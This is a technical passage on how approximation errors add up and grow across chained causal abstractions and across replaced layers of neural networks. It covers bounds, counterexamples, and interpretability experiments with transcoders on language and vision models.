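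Approximating first can fail as well. In another of their examples, three low-level variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all 0 unless someone intervenes. The abstraction map records whether $A$ and $B$ differ and whether $B$ and $C$ differ, and in the high-level model neither pair ever differs. Setting $B$ to 1 makes both pairs differ, so the error is $\sqrt 2$ in Euclidean distance. An exact low-level counterpart of the high-level model would have to keep all three variables equal under every intervention. Because an intervention can set either $A$ or $B$, each would have to depend on the other, which again creates a loop.

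This second kind of failure can't occur in a constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables. Beckers and colleagues prove that an approximate low-level model with $H$ as its exact abstraction then always exists and can be found efficiently. Their construction essentially rewrites $H$ in low-level variables. It translates an intervention to the high level, runs $H$, and picks a low-level state that $\tau$ maps to the result. The theorem doesn't limit how far this model is from the original network in low-level terms, so the approximation in this split may be poor.

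### Average errors and mismatched interventions

The bounds so far use the error on the worst intervention at each step, so they hold whichever interventions on $M'$ the second step uses. Researchers who estimate errors by sampling usually report averages, and for averages the choice of interventions matters.

Méloux and colleagues prove that the causal abstraction error (CAE), their average over sampled interventions, is additive when the distance is total variation:

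$$\mathrm{CAE}(M \to M'') \le \mathrm{CAE}(M \to M') + \mathrm{CAE}(M' \to M'').$$

If the first error is zero, the composite's error equals the second. The proof again combines the triangle inequality with the fact that processing never enlarges the distance, then averages both sides. But the proof assumes that the intervention distributions match across levels. In the bottom-up version, the second error has to be an average over exactly the interventions on $M'$ that come from the sampled interventions on the network. In the top-down version, the first error has to be an average over the interventions on $M'$ that come from $M''$, and drawing network interventions in two stages has to give the same distribution as drawing them in one. According to Méloux and colleagues, it is sufficient that all the sampling is uniform and every cell has the same size, but the ten activations discussed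 earlier don't meet this condition.

The assumption is easy to break by accident. Suppose a network has an input $x$ and a hidden variable $h$ that takes the values 1 to 50. It outputs $x + h$, except when $h = 50$, when it outputs $x$. The model $M'$ says that the output is always $x + h$. If we force $h$ to each of its values equally often and count every wrong output as an error of 1, the average error of $M'$ is 0.02. Now suppose someone who cares only about the case $h = 50$ simplifies $M'$ to $M''$, which allows only the intervention that forces $h$ to 50 and predicts $x + 50$. $M''$ agrees perfectly with $M'$, so the second error is zero. But $M''$ is wrong about the network every time, so the composite's error is 1, whereas adding the two errors would give a bound of 0.02.

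A correction factor repairs the bound. Let $e(j)$ be the first step's error for the intervention $j$ on $M'$. Let $P(j)$ be the probability of $j$ in the tests of the first step, and $Q(j)$ its probability among the interventions that $M''$ actually leads to. The average error in the tests is $\varepsilon = \sum_j P(j)\,e(j)$. What we need is the average under $Q$:

$$\sum_j Q(j)\,e(j) = \sum_j \frac{Q(j)}{P(j)}\,P(j)\,e(j) \le R\,\varepsilon, \qquad R = \max_j \frac{Q(j)}{P(j)}.$$

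If the second step has an average error of $\delta$, the composite's error is therefore at most

$$R\,\varepsilon + \delta.$$

When the distributions match, $R$ is 1 and the bound reduces to the one in the theorem. In the example, $Q$ puts all its probability on one intervention that has probability 1/50 under $P$, so $R$ is 50 and the bound is $50 \times 0.02 + 0 = 1$, which is the true error. In the bottom-up version, $R$ multiplies the second error instead, and the bound is $\varepsilon + R\,\delta$.

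If $M''$ leads to even one intervention that the tests never included, $R$ is infinite. For a distance that can't exceed 1, such as total variation, the bound $\varepsilon + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) + \delta$ stays finite, because the average under $Q$ can exceed the average under $P$ by at most the total probability that $Q$ adds. This second bound is useful when the mismatch is small, and $R$ is useful when it is moderate. Neither helps much when many units are involved. In Asiaee's tests on handwritten digits, for example, each of 256 units was swapped with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5. Going from the first distribution to the second makes a swap of all 256 units $5^{256}$ times as likely, so $R$ is about $10^{179}$.

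It is usually better to avoid the mismatch by testing $M'$ on the interventions that $M''$ needs. We can also reuse old tests by multiplying each recorded error by $Q(j)/P(j)$ before averaging. This gives an unbiased estimate of the first step's error under $Q$, as long as the tests had some chance of including every intervention that $Q$ uses. But in the example only one test in 50 would have a nonzero weight. If we have a worst-case bound for the first step, we can add $\delta$ to it without retesting or reweighting.

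Méloux and colleagues also remark that small errors still guarantee a small composite error when one uses KL divergence, if the log ratios have a fixed limit. This seems to contradict the air conditioners. For any three distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, r) = \mathrm{KL}(p, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q, r) + \Delta, \qquad |\Delta| \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \cdot \max_n \left|\ln \frac{q(n)}{r(n)}\right|.$$

For the air conditioners, the total variation distance between $M$ and $M'$ is 0.22, and the largest log ratio between $M'$ and $M''$ is about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The extra term may therefore be as large as 2.0, but it is actually about 0.9, so the two results agree. The extra term goes to zero as the errors shrink if the log ratios have a fixed limit, but Rischel and Weichwald's construction lets the log ratios grow without limit.

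Even with a fixed limit on the log ratios, the extra term shrinks slowly as the divergences shrink. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If both steps have a divergence of 0.0001 and the log ratios stay below 4.6, the extra term can be as large as about 0.065, more than 300 times the sum of the two divergences. Language models give every possible next word some probability, so their log ratios are finite, but they can be large. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and another gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is about 18.

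### Equivalent explanations of different networks

A researcher may also want to chain comparisons between networks. If a small network works like a medium-sized one, and the medium-sized one works like a large one, an explanation of the small network might apply to the large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define when two networks share an explanation without requiring anyone to write it down. They call a high-level causal model of a network an interpretation, and it is $\eta$-faithful if its output is within $\eta$ of the network's. They show that an $\eta$-faithful interpretation of an $\eta$-faithful interpretation is $2\eta$-faithful to the original network, which is the triangle inequality applied to outputs.

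Their definition of equivalence compares sets of networks. An implementation of an interpretation is any choice of equations for the network's variables that the interpretation describes faithfully under one of the allowed abstraction maps. Two interpretations are $\varepsilon$-approximately equivalent if the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations is less than $\varepsilon$. This distance is the furthest that any member of either set can be from the other set. For example, if the two sets were the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3 on a line, the distance would be 1.

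When we chain equivalences of this kind, their tolerances add, as they do for bisimulation. Suppose interpretation $A_1$ is $\varepsilon_1$-equivalent to $A_2$, and $A_2$ is $\varepsilon_2$-equivalent to $A_3$. Every implementation of $A_1$ is less than $\varepsilon_1$ from some implementation of $A_2$, which is less than $\varepsilon_2$ from some implementation of $A_3$. The same argument works in reverse, so $A_1$ and $A_3$ are equivalent with tolerance $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. They need not be equivalent with either of the original tolerances. For example, if the implementations of $A_3$ fill the interval from 2 to 4, they are at distance 1 from the interval for $A_2$ but 2 from the interval for $A_1$.

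The argument relies on the implementations of $A_2$, so both comparisons have to use the same set of them, which requires the same network variables, allowed abstraction maps and metric. Networks of different sizes have different variables, and Sun and Toneva compare two interpretations by choosing one network's variables for both. If the comparison of $A_1$ with $A_2$ uses the small network's variables and the comparison of $A_2$ with $A_3$ uses the large one's, the two tolerances refer to different sets of implementations, so we can't add them.

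In practice nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, and check whether a network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Activations are closer if a linear map can convert one set into the other with less error. The score is 1 if each result occurs half the time, and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

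They tried this on hand-designed algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two types. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families, which fits earlier findings that they solve this task differently. Sun and Toneva conclude that someone could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to understand how the largest one in the test, with 2.8 billion, does the task.

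Congruity itself isn't transitive. It records how often one distance is smaller than another, so a first network can be hard to tell from a second, and the second from a third, while the first and third are easy to tell apart, like the first and last of the eleven activations. A few mixed pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models scored higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. A chain of high scores through such a pair could connect two networks that work differently.

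Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between activations that underlies the score satisfies the triangle inequality. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations, which consists of this activation distance, some smaller terms, and the diameters of both sets of implementations. The diameters don't vanish even if the interpretations are identical, so applying the bound to each link of a chain and summing the results adds two diameters per link. It is better to add up the activation distances along the chain first and then apply the bound once, to the first and last networks, because the total then includes only two diameters, however long the chain is.

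## Errors passed from layer to layer

Each model in the chains above described the whole network more coarsely than the one before it. Errors also build up inside a single coarse model if it follows the network layer by layer. Suppose step 1 of the model approximates layer 1, step 2 approximates layer 2, and so on, with each step working on the previous step's output. Even if step 2 approximates its layer well, it starts from step 1's slightly wrong output and can make that error larger or smaller.

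When one abstraction is applied after another, their errors add as long as the abstraction maps don't stretch distances, and a researcher can often choose maps and units that don't. But stretching between layers is part of the computation that the coarse model has to reproduce, so a faithful model can't avoid it.

### A bound for many layers

Let $h_i = f_i(h_{i-1})$ be the network's activations after layer $i$, and let $s_i = g_i(s_{i-1})$ be the coarse model's state after step $i$. An abstraction map $\tau_i$ translates $h_i$ into a state of the coarse model. Both models start from the same input, so $s_0 = \tau_0(h_0)$. The error after step $i$ is $e_i = d(\tau_i(h_i), s_i)$.

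We need two numbers for each step. The first, $\varepsilon_i$, is the largest error that step $i$ makes when it starts from the correct state, $\tau_{i-1}(h_{i-1})$. The other is $L_i$, the Lipschitz constant of $g_i$, which limits how much step $i$ can stretch distances. Now compare both models with the state that step $i$ would have produced from the correct starting point. By the triangle inequality,

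$$e_i \le d\big(\tau_i(h_i),\, g_i(\tau_{i-1}(h_{i-1}))\big) + d\big(g_i(\tau_{i-1}(h_{i-1})),\, g_i(s_{i-1})\big) \le \varepsilon_i + L_i\, e_{i-1}.$$

Since $e_0 = 0$, we get $e_1 \le \varepsilon_1$, then $e_2 \le \varepsilon_2 + L_2\varepsilon_1$, then $e_3 \le \varepsilon_3 + L_3\varepsilon_2 + L_3L_2\varepsilon_1$. After $n$ layers,

$$e_n \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, L_{i+1} L_{i+2} \cdots L_n.$$

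The error a step introduces is multiplied by the constants of all later steps. The table shows the result for twelve layers that each introduce an error of 0.01 and share the same constant $L$. The last column assumes that the coarse state is a single number and that each error is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| $L$ | Bound on the total error | Part of the bound due to layer 1 | Typical total error with random signs |
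|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 2.57 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

With $L = 0.8$, the bound stays below 0.05 however many layers we add, because each layer shrinks the error it receives. With $L = 1.5$, a third of the bound comes from the first layer. Halving that layer's error lowers the bound by 0.43, while halving the errors of all the last six layers lowers it by only 0.10.

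An intervention can interrupt the build-up of error. If we set all of layer 6 in the network and put the coarse model in the matching state, the error there is zero, and only the last six steps contribute. For $L = 1.5$, the bound falls from 2.57 to 0.21. But each later $\varepsilon_i$ has to hold for the activations that the intervention produces, which may differ from those on ordinary inputs.

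### When the bound is too pessimistic

No tighter bound follows from $\varepsilon_i$ and $L_i$ alone. If every layer multiplies a number by 1.5 and every step of the coarse model also adds 0.01, the total error after twelve layers is 2.57, which equals the bound. Most models have a smaller total error, because the bound assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. If the steps alternately add and subtract 0.01, the total error is 0.51 for $L = 1.5$ and zero for $L = 1$.

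The Lipschitz constant is also a worst case over directions. A layer that doubles its input along one of 100 perpendicular directions and halves it along the other 99 has a constant of 2, but it typically shrinks an error that points in a random direction to 0.54 times its size. Over twelve such layers, an error from before the first layer shrinks to about 0.0006 of its size if each layer doubles a new random direction, but typically grows by a factor of 410 if they all double the same one. The bound allows a factor of 4,096 in either case.

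In a transformer, most layers add their result to the incoming activations instead of replacing them. If the added part has Lipschitz constant $K$, we know only that the whole layer's constant is at most $1 + K$. The layer may still shrink errors, for example when the added part partly cancels the incoming activations, but we can't tell that from $K$ alone. A bound calculated from these constants therefore usually grows with every layer, even if the errors shrink.

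### States that either match or don't

Some coarse models have discrete states, such as which of two inputs is larger. For these models, we can set the distance between two states to 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that step $i$ gives the wrong state when it starts from the right one. Every deterministic step has a constant of at most 1 under this distance, since equal states lead to equal results and no two states are more than 1 apart. The probability that the final state is wrong is therefore at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$. If each of twelve steps fails on 2% of inputs, the final state is wrong on at most 24% of them.

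If the failures are independent and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the final state is wrong with probability $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or about 21.5%. The probability would reach the bound of 24% only if no two steps failed on the same input.

Total variation distance works poorly for deterministic layers with continuous activations, even though errors measured with it add along a chain of descriptions. It counts any two different values as completely different, and a deterministic layer gives one activation for each input, so $\varepsilon_i$ is 1 even if the coarse model predicts 0.501 instead of 0.500. Pooling the activations from many inputs may not help, because in a finite sample the predicted and actual activations can still have no value in common.

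Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ran into this problem with a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. According to Neel Nanda and colleagues' earlier explanation, the network turns both numbers into sines and cosines, combines these into the sine and cosine of the sum, and picks the answer that fits best. Palumbo and colleagues compared the network's state with the explanation's state after each step and counted any difference as a mismatch. After the first step, the states never matched without rounding, but they did match when rounded to three decimal places. After the second step, they differed on every input even when rounded to one decimal place.

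They got a perfect match there only by treating two states as equal when both have the same effect on the final answer of the network and of the explanation. Like the causal partition, this groups states by their exact effects, with no tolerance. As a result, testing the second step can find almost nothing that testing the final answer would miss, and they acknowledge that such groupings limit how well one can check the network's internal behaviour.

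Total variation works better at the output, where a language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word). If no logit is off by more than $\delta$, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at most $\delta/2$. One can therefore use an ordinary distance between activations up to the logits, then convert it to a bound on total variation.

### Beside the network or inside it

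So far, we have run the coarse model and the network on the same input and compared their states without changing the network. We therefore have to measure each $\varepsilon_i$ on the unmodified network's activations.

One can also put the approximations into the network in place of its layers. The activations of the modified network are $\hat h_i = g_i(\hat h_{i-1})$, where $g_i$ now has to produce full activations instead of a short summary. There are two ways to derive a bound for this case, and they require different measurements:

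| State used in the triangle inequality | Where to measure $\varepsilon_i$ | Whose Lipschitz constant to use |
|---|---|---|
| $g_i(h_{i-1})$ | On the unmodified network's activations | The approximation's |
| $f_i(\hat h_{i-1})$ | On the modified network's activations | The original layer's |

Combining an error from one row with a constant from the other gives no valid bound. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 and both layers of a small network copy it. The approximations are

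$$g_1(x) = x + 0.01, \qquad g_2(x) = x + 100x(1 - x).$$

$g_2$ is exact on the unmodified network's activations, which are 0 and 1, but it receives 0.01 or 1.01 from $g_1$. It turns 0.01 into 1 and 1.01 into 0, so the modified network gives the wrong answer on both inputs. Estimating the total error from $g_2$'s exactness on 0 and 1 and the replaced layer's constant of 1 would incorrectly give 0.01.

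Either row of the table would have shown that a large error was possible. The constant of $g_2$ on this range is 101, so the first row gives a bound of $0 + 101 \times 0.01 = 1.01$. On the modified network's activations, $g_2$ is wrong by up to 1.01, so the second row gives a bound of $1.01 + 1 \times 0.01 = 1.02$.

People usually train approximations on the unmodified network's activations, because they can record these once and reuse them. The first row then applies, and the danger is an approximation that fits the recorded activations closely but changes sharply between them.

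### Testing one step and testing all the steps so far

Palumbo and colleagues propose four tests that separate these cases. They divide the network and its explanation into the same number of components. One map reads the explanation's states off the activations, like $\tau$, and another turns those states back into activations. The tests differ in how many components they cover and in what they compare:

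| | One component | Every component up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare internal states | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Put the result into the network and compare final answers | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each test gives the probability of a mismatch. If this probability is at most $\varepsilon$ for component equivalence at every component, then it is at most $i\varepsilon$ for prefix equivalence after $i$ components, which is the bound given above for discrete states.

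There is no such bound for replaceability. For example, suppose layer 1 of a network makes two copies of an input bit and layer 2 outputs the first copy. In the explanation, step 1 gets the first copy right but flips the second, and step 2 outputs the second copy. Replacing only layer 1 doesn't change the output, because layer 2 reads the first copy. Replacing only layer 2 doesn't change it either, because both of the network's copies are correct. Replacing both makes every answer wrong. Palumbo and colleagues derive a bound only under the strong assumptions that no component of the network loses information and that the two maps are exact inverses.

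Their main case study is a two-layer transformer that classifies logical formulas as satisfiable or not. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and up to five variables. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. The network is right 99.76% of the time. In the explanation, the first component parses the text into clauses. The second has 34 units, each of which responds to formulas satisfied by particular assignments. The third outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 units is active.

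To see how errors pass from layer to layer, Palumbo and colleagues also introduced errors into the explanation by making its first component replace each clause with a random one 1% of the time. The table gives the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals for the share of mismatches.

| Test | After component 1 | After component 2 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
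| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Component equivalence, damaged | 9.42% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix equivalence, damaged | 9.55% | 21.2% | 3.15% |

The damage raises the error of the final answer from 1.28% to 3.15%. Component equivalence doesn't show this increase because it tests components 2 and 3 from correct starting states, so their numbers don't change.

The final errors are also far below the bound. For the undamaged explanation, the three component errors add up to about 18.6%, but the final answer is wrong at most 1.28% of the time. Several units usually respond to the same satisfiable formula, and one active unit is enough for the answer, so a mistake about a single unit rarely changes the result. A simpler explanation of the 34 units was wrong about their states on 30.9% of formulas, yet its final answers were wrong on only 0.29%. The simpler explanation is therefore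 the better choice for predicting the network's answers, but not for learning what its units do.

Replacement requires mapping the explanation's states back to activations, which adds a source of error that running side by side doesn't have. Palumbo and colleagues count a unit as active if its activation exceeds 0.5, but they set active units to 2 when they put the explanation's states into the network. Replacing the first two components this way changed 1.28% of the answers. Using the lower value changed 24.9%, although the explanation's states were the same.

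### Checks at each layer and checks at the output

The single-step test applies to any causal model. A coarse model is a locally consistent abstraction if, for each of its variables, computing one step in the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then computing one step in the coarse model. When the match is only approximate, the total error is the sum of the errors at the individual steps. IIA, by contrast, scores only the final answer after a swap.

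If every local error is zero for all the states a step could receive, the bound above guarantees that the total error at the output is also zero. Local and output checks can disagree when the match is approximate or when someone tests only some states.

Only a check at the output detects some errors. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is extremely sensitive to small changes, and the coarse model does the same calculation with less precise numbers. Every step matches almost perfectly. But if each step doubles the error, then after 24 steps a rounding error of 0.00000006 has grown to about 1, and the two simulations no longer resemble each other. The coarse model is then useless for predicting where the pendulum will be, though it would be odd to call it a bad account of how the network works, since it contains exactly the right rules.

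Duplicated parts cause a similar disagreement. Suppose a network computes $a = x$ and $b = x$ and outputs their average, while the coarse model has only $A = x$ and $Y = A$. Each step of the coarse model gives the right value on every ordinary input. But if we copy $a$ from a run with $x = 2$ into a run with $x = 0$, and set $A$ to 2 to match, the network outputs 1 and the coarse model outputs 2. A local check can also miss a variable that is constant on all the tested inputs. A coarse model that replaces this variable with a fixed number will look right at every step until an intervention earlier in the network changes the variable.

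Some errors can be detected only by checking the internal steps. For example, a coarse model can contain a circuit that the network doesn't have. If the circuit doesn't affect the output, swaps never reveal it, because the final answers still agree. A local check may reveal it, because the check requires a map that computes the invented variables from the activations, and there may be no such map if the allowed maps are simple enough. Palumbo and colleagues discuss another example, in which the network has an internal variable equal to $1/x$ and the explanation has $x$ instead. Swaps can't distinguish the two, just as they couldn't distinguish $3x$ from $2x$ earlier. Comparing internal states through linear maps can, because no linear map turns $1/x$ into $x$ on three or more different inputs.

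Causal scrubbing also checks only the network's output. It swaps activations between inputs that the coarse model treats as equivalent and tests whether the output changes. A coarse model in which every variable copies the whole input always passes, because it treats no two inputs as equivalent and so allows no swaps. The standard version also compares average outputs, so it reports no error if the swaps make the output too high on half of the inputs and too low by the same amount on the rest.

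An abstraction error that compares every high-level variable after interventions at any layer covers both kinds of failure. It takes more work than comparing only the output, because it requires an explicit abstraction map for each layer.

### Replacing many layers of a trained network

The largest experiments of this kind put approximations called transcoders into transformers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input using many units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often say what a feature responds to, but this is much harder to do for the MLP's own units.

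In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. With ten million features, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had trained the features on the original model's activations, but in the modified model each layer receives activations that earlier approximations have already distorted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives about 50% for this kind of full replacement.

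Agreement can fall to 50% without any layer being very wrong. The model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer has none. If each replacement independently spoiled the answer 4% of the time and nothing repaired it, agreement would be $0.96^{17}$, or almost exactly 50%.

The figure also depends on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, which excludes the easy ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts chosen to study how AI agents use memory, so the two numbers aren't comparable. For images, there may be no single right answer to agree on. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 targeted MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and compared the results on 512 prompts. The images differed from the originals but showed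 qualitatively the same things.

Because of the gap, Ameisen and colleagues analyze individual prompts using a corrected version. For each prompt, they measure the difference between each approximation and the original MLP, add it back as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns. The corrected model reproduces every activation and output exactly, but only because of these corrections.

Its errors reappear under intervention. The same small change to both models' activations produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Errors in the size of the effects were worse than errors in their direction, especially with larger sets of features.

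Cross-layer features shorten the chain of approximations because an early feature can contribute directly to a late layer. In the same tests, errors grew slightly faster over several layers with the largest ordinary transcoders than with cross-layer ones. But these direct contributions may not exist in the original network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on LessWrong, shows in a small logical model that cross-layer transcoders can turn a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step computations. The outputs still match, but they are computed differently than in the original network, and the usual penalty for too many active features can encourage this.

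#### How the damage grows with the number of layers

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced different numbers of layers in CLIP, a twelve-layer model that classifies images by matching them with text. They always replaced the last layer. The table gives the share of images classified correctly in three datasets.

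| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 | 61.20% | 43.10% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 | 62.08% | 43.10% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 | 54.84% | 41.34% | 75.36% |
| All 12 | 51.12% | 39.12% | 68.90% |

Replacing the last five layers is harmless, and almost all of the damage comes from extending the replacement to earlier layers. Poor early approximations don't explain this, since on CIFAR-100 the approximations account for at least 96% of the variation in the MLP's output at the first layer, compared with about 86% around the eighth to tenth layers, where they are worst. The pattern fits the bound, in which early errors pass through more layers and so can grow more.

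Another reason is specific to this kind of network. CLIP takes its answer from one special position, while the other positions hold patches of the image. Errors at the patches affect the answer only if attention carries them to the special position. No attention follows the MLP in the last layer, so the errors it makes at the patches can't reach that position. With all twelve MLPs replaced at the special position only, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 61.74%.

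The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of the number of layers, because every larger replacement also starts earlier. Replacing only the first few layers would help separate them. Accuracy also stays the same if the modified network loses some correct answers and gains as many others, so agreement with the original network may have fallen even where accuracy didn't.

#### Approximations that correct each other

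In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained all the layers' approximations together. They compared a language model for mathematics, with 28 layers and 7 billion parameters, with a version of it trained to reason at length. They kept the original model's MLPs and added a small transcoder to each, which had to supply only the difference that the reasoning training had made. This is much easier than replacing an MLP completely.

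Without the transcoders, the combined model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 28.5% of positions. With them, it differed at 13.6% when an average of 0.1 features per layer were active and at 9.2% when the average was ten. Hu and colleagues also approximated only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single one. The output was always closer to the reasoning model's than when they approximated all 28 layers, and it got steadily closer as they restored more of the original layers.

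This result depended on how Hu and colleagues trained the transcoders. Part of the training ran the reasoning model's activations through the remaining approximate layers, and the approximate activations through the remaining layers of the reasoning model, and penalized differences in the output. This exposed each approximation to both kinds of activations in the table of bounds. Without this part, the activations stayed close to the original ones, but replacing only some of the layers did much more damage. Later approximations may have learned to correct the errors of earlier ones. Such corrections help when all the approximations run together, but they introduce errors when the earlier layers are the original ones.

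#### Errors that later layers ignore

A layer's error is usually measured as the squared distance between the true and the approximate output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that this measure can rank two approximations in the wrong order. They kept only the most active of an MLP's own units (about 50 works well, they find) instead of training new features, and adjusted the result with a learned linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, this reproduced the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in other models.

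Part of the explanation may be that they trained the linear map to match the final probabilities as well as the layer's output. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. In terms of the bound, the transcoders have a smaller $\varepsilon_i$ in squared distance, but more of their error lies in directions that later layers amplify or use. A distance that gave more weight to those directions would rank the two approximations correctly, but finding those directions requires studying the later layers.

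## What hard partitions still do better

In the earlier example of twelve layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, errors of 0.01 per layer could grow to 2.57. A digital computer can run billions of steps without errors building up this way because its parts repeatedly push each voltage back to one of two levels. A partition with well-separated cells can also keep errors from building up in a causal model. Partitions can be easier to compute than other groupings, too. And anyone who uses a description eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision about it.

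### Rounding away the error

Suppose each coarse state $s$ after layer $i$ has a typical activation $p_i(s)$, and let $m_i$ be the smallest distance between any two of these points. An approximation of layer $i$ starts exactly at the right point and lands within $\varepsilon_i$ of the right next point. We then round to the nearest point. This gives exactly the right point if

$$\varepsilon_i < \frac{m_i}{2},$$

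because every wrong point is then more than $m_i/2$ away. The next step starts with no error. If the condition holds at every layer, the final state is exact, regardless of the number of layers and their Lipschitz constants. With errors of 0.01, the points only have to be more than 0.02 apart.

A coarse model can round after every step, but a network has no separate rounding operation, so its own layers have to keep the activations near the right points. To state this condition, give each coarse state a region $R_i(s)$ of activations, with no overlap between regions. If $f_i$ is the network's layer and $g_i$ is the coarse model's step, we need

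$$f_i(h) \in R_i(g_i(s)) \quad \text{for every } h \in R_{i-1}(s).$$

An activation that starts in the right region is then in the right region after every layer. Méloux and colleagues include a similar requirement, dynamic causal consistency, among their metrics. Under this requirement, two low-level states with the same label must still share a label one step later. It comes from work on the brain by Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues.

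A layer can meet this condition even if it stretches some distances. For example, $f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$ leaves the coarse states 0 and 1 where they are. Its Lipschitz constant between them is 1.5, but it stretches distances most around 0.5 and is flat at 0 and 1, so it maps 0.1 to 0.028. If twelve such layers each add 0.01, an activation that starts at 0 ends at about 0.0103, far below the bound of 2.57 calculated from the Lipschitz constant.

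The function can absorb errors of up to about 0.096 per layer indefinitely. If each layer adds an error of 0.15 instead, an activation that starts at 0 passes 0.5 at the seventh layer, and later layers pull it towards 1. Resetting removes small errors, but if errors push an activation across the boundary, resetting moves it to the wrong state.

### A circuit with a margin

The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues includes a transistor circuit that adds two bits. The low-level model simulates the voltages in four NAND gates and an inverter. In the high-level model, the sum bit is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the carry bit is 1 if both are. The abstraction map assigns 0 to voltages from −0.5 to 0.5 volts and 1 to voltages from 4.5 to 5.5 volts. Other voltages have no high-level value.

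To break this abstraction, Méloux and colleagues add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 volts to every point in the circuit, including the power supply. The table gives the probabilities for a point that would be at exactly 0 volts without noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Voltage leaves the range for 0 | Voltage is closer to 5 V than to 0 V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 V | 32% | 0.00003% |
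| 1.0 V | 62% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 V | 74% | 4.8% |

Rounding to the nearer level tolerates errors of up to 2.5 volts, five times what the abstraction map allows. With noise of 0.5 volts, the circuit almost never resets to the wrong level. Tripling the noise to 1.5 volts makes it do so about once in 21 readings. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve is wrong is then 44%.

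The measured error also depends on how close the tested states are to the edges of the cells. In a noisy version of the benchmark's gene network, even the correct description scored worse when Méloux and colleagues sampled low-level states directly than when they started from high-level values. Some of the directly sampled states were near the edge of a cell, where noise is more likely to change the label.

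### Whether language models leave gaps

Engineers design circuits to have gaps between typical activations, but neural networks may not have them. If a network's typical activations fill a continuum, some are arbitrarily close together, so $m_i$ is zero and no positive error satisfies the margin condition. The evidence on whether language models have such gaps is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that training produces separate regions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed within a region but changed a lot at its boundary. Models with random weights showed no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

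Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs that later layers also correct errors. When they inserted artificial activations into a model, the layers gradually came to process them like natural ones. Most pairs of natural activations had a zone between them where the layers pushed nearby points apart, as $f$ does around 0.5. They used the regions separated by these zones to make a model switch from English to Chinese. On text unlike the data used for tuning, shifting every activation by the same tuned amount left 8.2% of next tokens clearly non-Chinese. Choosing the size of each shift so that the activation landed in the Chinese region reduced this modestly, to 6.6%. But they expect that very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, may still lie on a continuum.

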